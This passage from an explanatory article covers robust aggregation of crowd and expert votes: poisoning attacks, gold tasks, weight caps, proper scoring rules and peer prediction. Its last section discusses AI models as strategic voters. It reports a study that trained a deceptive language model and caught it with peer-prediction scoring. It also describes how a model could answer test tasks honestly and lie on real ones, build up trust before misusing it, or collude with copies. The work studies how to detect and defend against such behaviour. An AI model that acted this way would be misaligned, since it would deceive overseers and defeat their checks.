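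These figures overstate the damage in two ways. First, the attackers in the main tests knew every honest worker's answers, although their attack still beat the simpler ones when they knew those answers for only 30% of items. Second, Miao and colleagues counted changed results, some of which may have been corrections. Tahmasebian and colleagues avoided the second problem by measuring accuracy against the true answers.

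Weighted averages of numbers are vulnerable too. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked a method that gives more weight to workers whose scores are close to the group's. On the emotion scores described earlier, attackers who made up 10% of workers raised the average error to 93.69. If that figure uses squared distances, as their formula does, the typical shift was about 10 points on the scale from −100 to 100. A plain mean is not much safer, since one attacker who answers 100 when nine others answer 0 also shifts it by 10 points.

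### Hidden tests and limits on weight

Gold tasks work against strategic voters only if the voters cannot recognise them, so operators mix them in with ordinary work. If 5% of tasks are gold, a voter who lies on 20 random tasks has a 64% chance of lying on at least one gold task, while a voter who lies only once has a 5% chance. Hidden gold tasks discourage frequent lying but do little against someone who builds up weight and then lies on a single decision. Gold tasks also need to cover the kind of task the attacker cares about.

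A cap on weights limits the damage that one trusted voter can do. If no voter can have more than twice the weight of a 70% voter, the voter with 95 right answers can no longer overrule three others who agree. The group is then right on the attacked task 34.3% of the time instead of never, still below the 56% under equal votes. The same cap would also limit a real expert's influence. Gao and Zhou keep estimates away from 0 and 100%, which also caps the weights. With a margin of 10 percentage points, no log-odds weight can exceed 2.20.

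Caps don't prevent a voter from gaining influence through duplicate accounts, because each account gets its own allowance. Fang and colleagues propose a defence that limits the combined influence of a minority of attackers. It divides the workers on each item into groups, calculates a weighted average for each group, and uses the median of those averages. An extreme answer can then distort its own group's average without moving the result very far. This assumes that most groups contain few or no attackers.

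Their second defence estimates how much each worker influences the result and removes suspicious workers. Both defences substantially reduced errors in their tests. But removing influential workers could also exclude an honest expert who is right when the rest are wrong. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) applies a similar approach to votes, finding adversaries with an algorithm that builds on the full Dawid-Skene model.

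### Rewards for honest probabilities

A voter who reports a probability instead of just a choice can exaggerate, and some scoring methods reward this. In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) study experts who care about the weight an algorithm gives them. They compare these experts to pollsters, whose public ratings affect their future business.

Suppose an expert thinks an event has a 49% chance, and the system penalizes the distance between the report *p* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

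$$0.49(1-p)+0.51p=0.49+0.02p$$

so the best report is 0. If a second expert is certain that the event will happen, the system sees reports of 0 and 1 and has a tie, although the experts' true beliefs average 74.5%.

Squaring the distance removes the incentive. For a true belief *b*, the expected penalty becomes

$$b(1-p)^2+(1-b)p^2=(p-b)^2+b(1-b)$$

which is smallest when *p* equals *b*. A scoring rule with this property is a **proper scoring rule**. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that the standard weighted majority algorithm is truthful with squared distances if experts want the largest possible weight.

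The incentive to misreport is harder to remove when experts are scored by the plain distance between forecast and outcome. With honest experts, the deterministic algorithm's long-run loss is at most about twice the best expert's, but with selfish experts it can be four times the best expert's or more. Roughgarden and Schrijvers' truthful alternative guarantees a loss of at most about 3.4 times the best expert's.

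Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that an expert's influence depends on its share of the total weight. Scoring experts by squared distance alone doesn't make an expert truthful if it wants a larger share.

An expert can sometimes raise its expected share of the total weight by misreporting its belief. For example, three experts start with equal weights, and the system multiplies each weight by 1 minus half the squared distance between the expert's report and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Two experts report 0, while the third thinks the chance is 50%. If the event happens, the other two lose half their weight, so each unit of weight the third expert keeps is a larger share of the total. The third expert therefore gains by reporting about 53%, which raises its expected share from 38.55% to 38.57%.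 This gain is tiny, but other cases could give a larger one.

Freeman and colleagues fix this by updating the shares directly:

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}=\pi_i\Big[1-\eta\Big(\ell_i-\sum_j\pi_j\ell_j\Big)\Big]$$

Here *πᵢ* is expert *i*'s share, *ℓᵢ* is its loss under a proper scoring rule, and *η* sets the speed of learning. Each expert's share changes according to how its loss compares with the weighted average loss. The new share falls linearly as the expert's own loss rises, so the report with the lowest expected loss also gives the highest expected share. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains that any update linear in the loss has this property.

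With *K* experts and *T* rounds, the regret of this rule is at most 2√(*T* ln *K*). For 14 experts and 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 103, compared with 36 for Hedge. On data from a real forecasting contest, however, the rule's regret was almost the same as that of a standard algorithm.

The proof covers experts who think only about their share in the next round. An expert who plans further ahead might accept a loss now to gain more later. Freeman and colleagues simulated a truthful method for such experts, and its regret per round shrank. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends the theory to these experts, assuming their beliefs about different rounds are independent.

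All these methods need the true outcome after each round. They also assume that experts want influence for its own sake. A voter who wants the group to get one particular decision wrong will report honestly until that decision comes up, so rewarding honest reports doesn't stop the voter from building up weight beforehand.

### Scoring voters against one another

**Peer prediction** rewards voters for how their answers relate to other voters' answers, so it doesn't need known correct answers. The simplest version rewards voters whenever they agree, but those rewards are highest when everyone gives the same answer to every question.

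A better version subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each voter gives each answer on other tasks. The table shows the average reward for two voters on yes-or-no tasks where both answers are equally common.

| What both voters do | Reward for agreement | Reward after subtracting expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly, each right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.18 |
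| Always answer "yes" | 1 | 0 |
| Follow an irrelevant cue that says "yes" half the time | 1 | 0.50 |

The **Bayesian truth serum**, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each voter for an answer and a prediction of how the others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The idea is that people who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do, so an honest answer is the one most likely to be more common than predicted. The original version needs a very large group to guarantee that honest answering is an equilibrium, but later versions work with as few as three voters.

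The main objection is that honest answers are only one possible equilibrium. If nobody else's answers depend on the truth, a single voter gains nothing by looking for it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, add that voters can often coordinate on something that takes little effort to judge, as in the last row of the table. Students who grade essays, for example, could all judge by length. The paper also proves that, without trusted answers or advance knowledge of how the voters' information is related, no method of this kind can guarantee that honest, careful answers earn everyone the highest reward.

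Several replies make the bad equilibria less attractive:

- Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, adjust the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in a setting with two possible signals.
- The method in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) subtracts unsurprising agreement across tasks. No set of strategies pays more than honesty, and answering without looking at the task pays strictly less.
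- *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) keeps the uninformative equilibrium but pays nothing in it to anyone after the first participant.

These replies deal with voters who always say "yes", but they don't overcome the objection about essay length, because their guarantees assume each voter has only one piece of information about each task. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds another problem with simple rewards for agreement. Suppose graders can report only "high" or "low" but have finer impressions of quality. If the others become slightly more generous, a grader can expect a larger reward for calling a borderline essay "high", which makes the group more generous still. This can continue until the graders give every essay the same grade.

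Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite some in which people answered honestly and one in which they colluded to give uninformative answers.

They propose instead comparing a random sample of answers with those of a trusted evaluator and paying a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose careful work makes an answer right 80% of the time instead of 50%, a match with the trusted answer pays 10, and the effort costs the voter 0.3. Checking 10% of answers is enough to make careful work worthwhile, whatever the other voters do. They prove that the peer-prediction methods they examined, with the same kind of check added, need more trusted answers than this proposal does to make honesty the best-paying equilibrium. A peer-grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

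### AI models as strategic voters

Peer prediction has worked in some tests with language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), a small model predicts one participant's answer twice, first without and then with another participant's answer to the same question. The second participant's score is the improvement:

$$\log P(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer})-\log P(\text{target's answer})$$

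An honest, informative answer should help the small model predict the others' answers, and should help more than a false answer if the others are mostly honest.

Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The model that calculated the scores had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

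They also tested how well the scores separated honest from deceptive participants. An ordinary judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participant was over 100 times larger than the scoring model. Peer prediction took roughly two to three times as much computation as an ordinary judge.

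The theory covers a model that deceives alone, and in the training experiment only one of the four participants had instructions to deceive. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. A panel of copies that all told the same lie could help predict one another's answers very well. The deceptive models were also following prompts or training, so the results don't show whether a model would choose to build up a score and then misuse it.

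*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies peer prediction to a panel of models that judge another model's answers. The judges earn rewards based on one another's reports, and the model being judged learns to match their majority. The analysis covers only strategies close to a reference strategy, such as honest reporting, so it leaves out the distant equilibria that worry critics of peer prediction.

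Gold tasks have an extra weakness with AI voters, because a model that can tell a test from real work could answer the tests honestly and lie elsewhere. Its score would then be a poor guide to its real votes. An operator can instead pick real decisions at random after the vote and then establish the right answers. The model couldn't tell which decisions would be checked when it voted, although such checks are still unlikely to catch a model that lies only once.

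AI voters might also collude without planning to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits suggested by other agents. However, those agents were cheating on tasks, not voting, and it is still unclear how strong the effect is.
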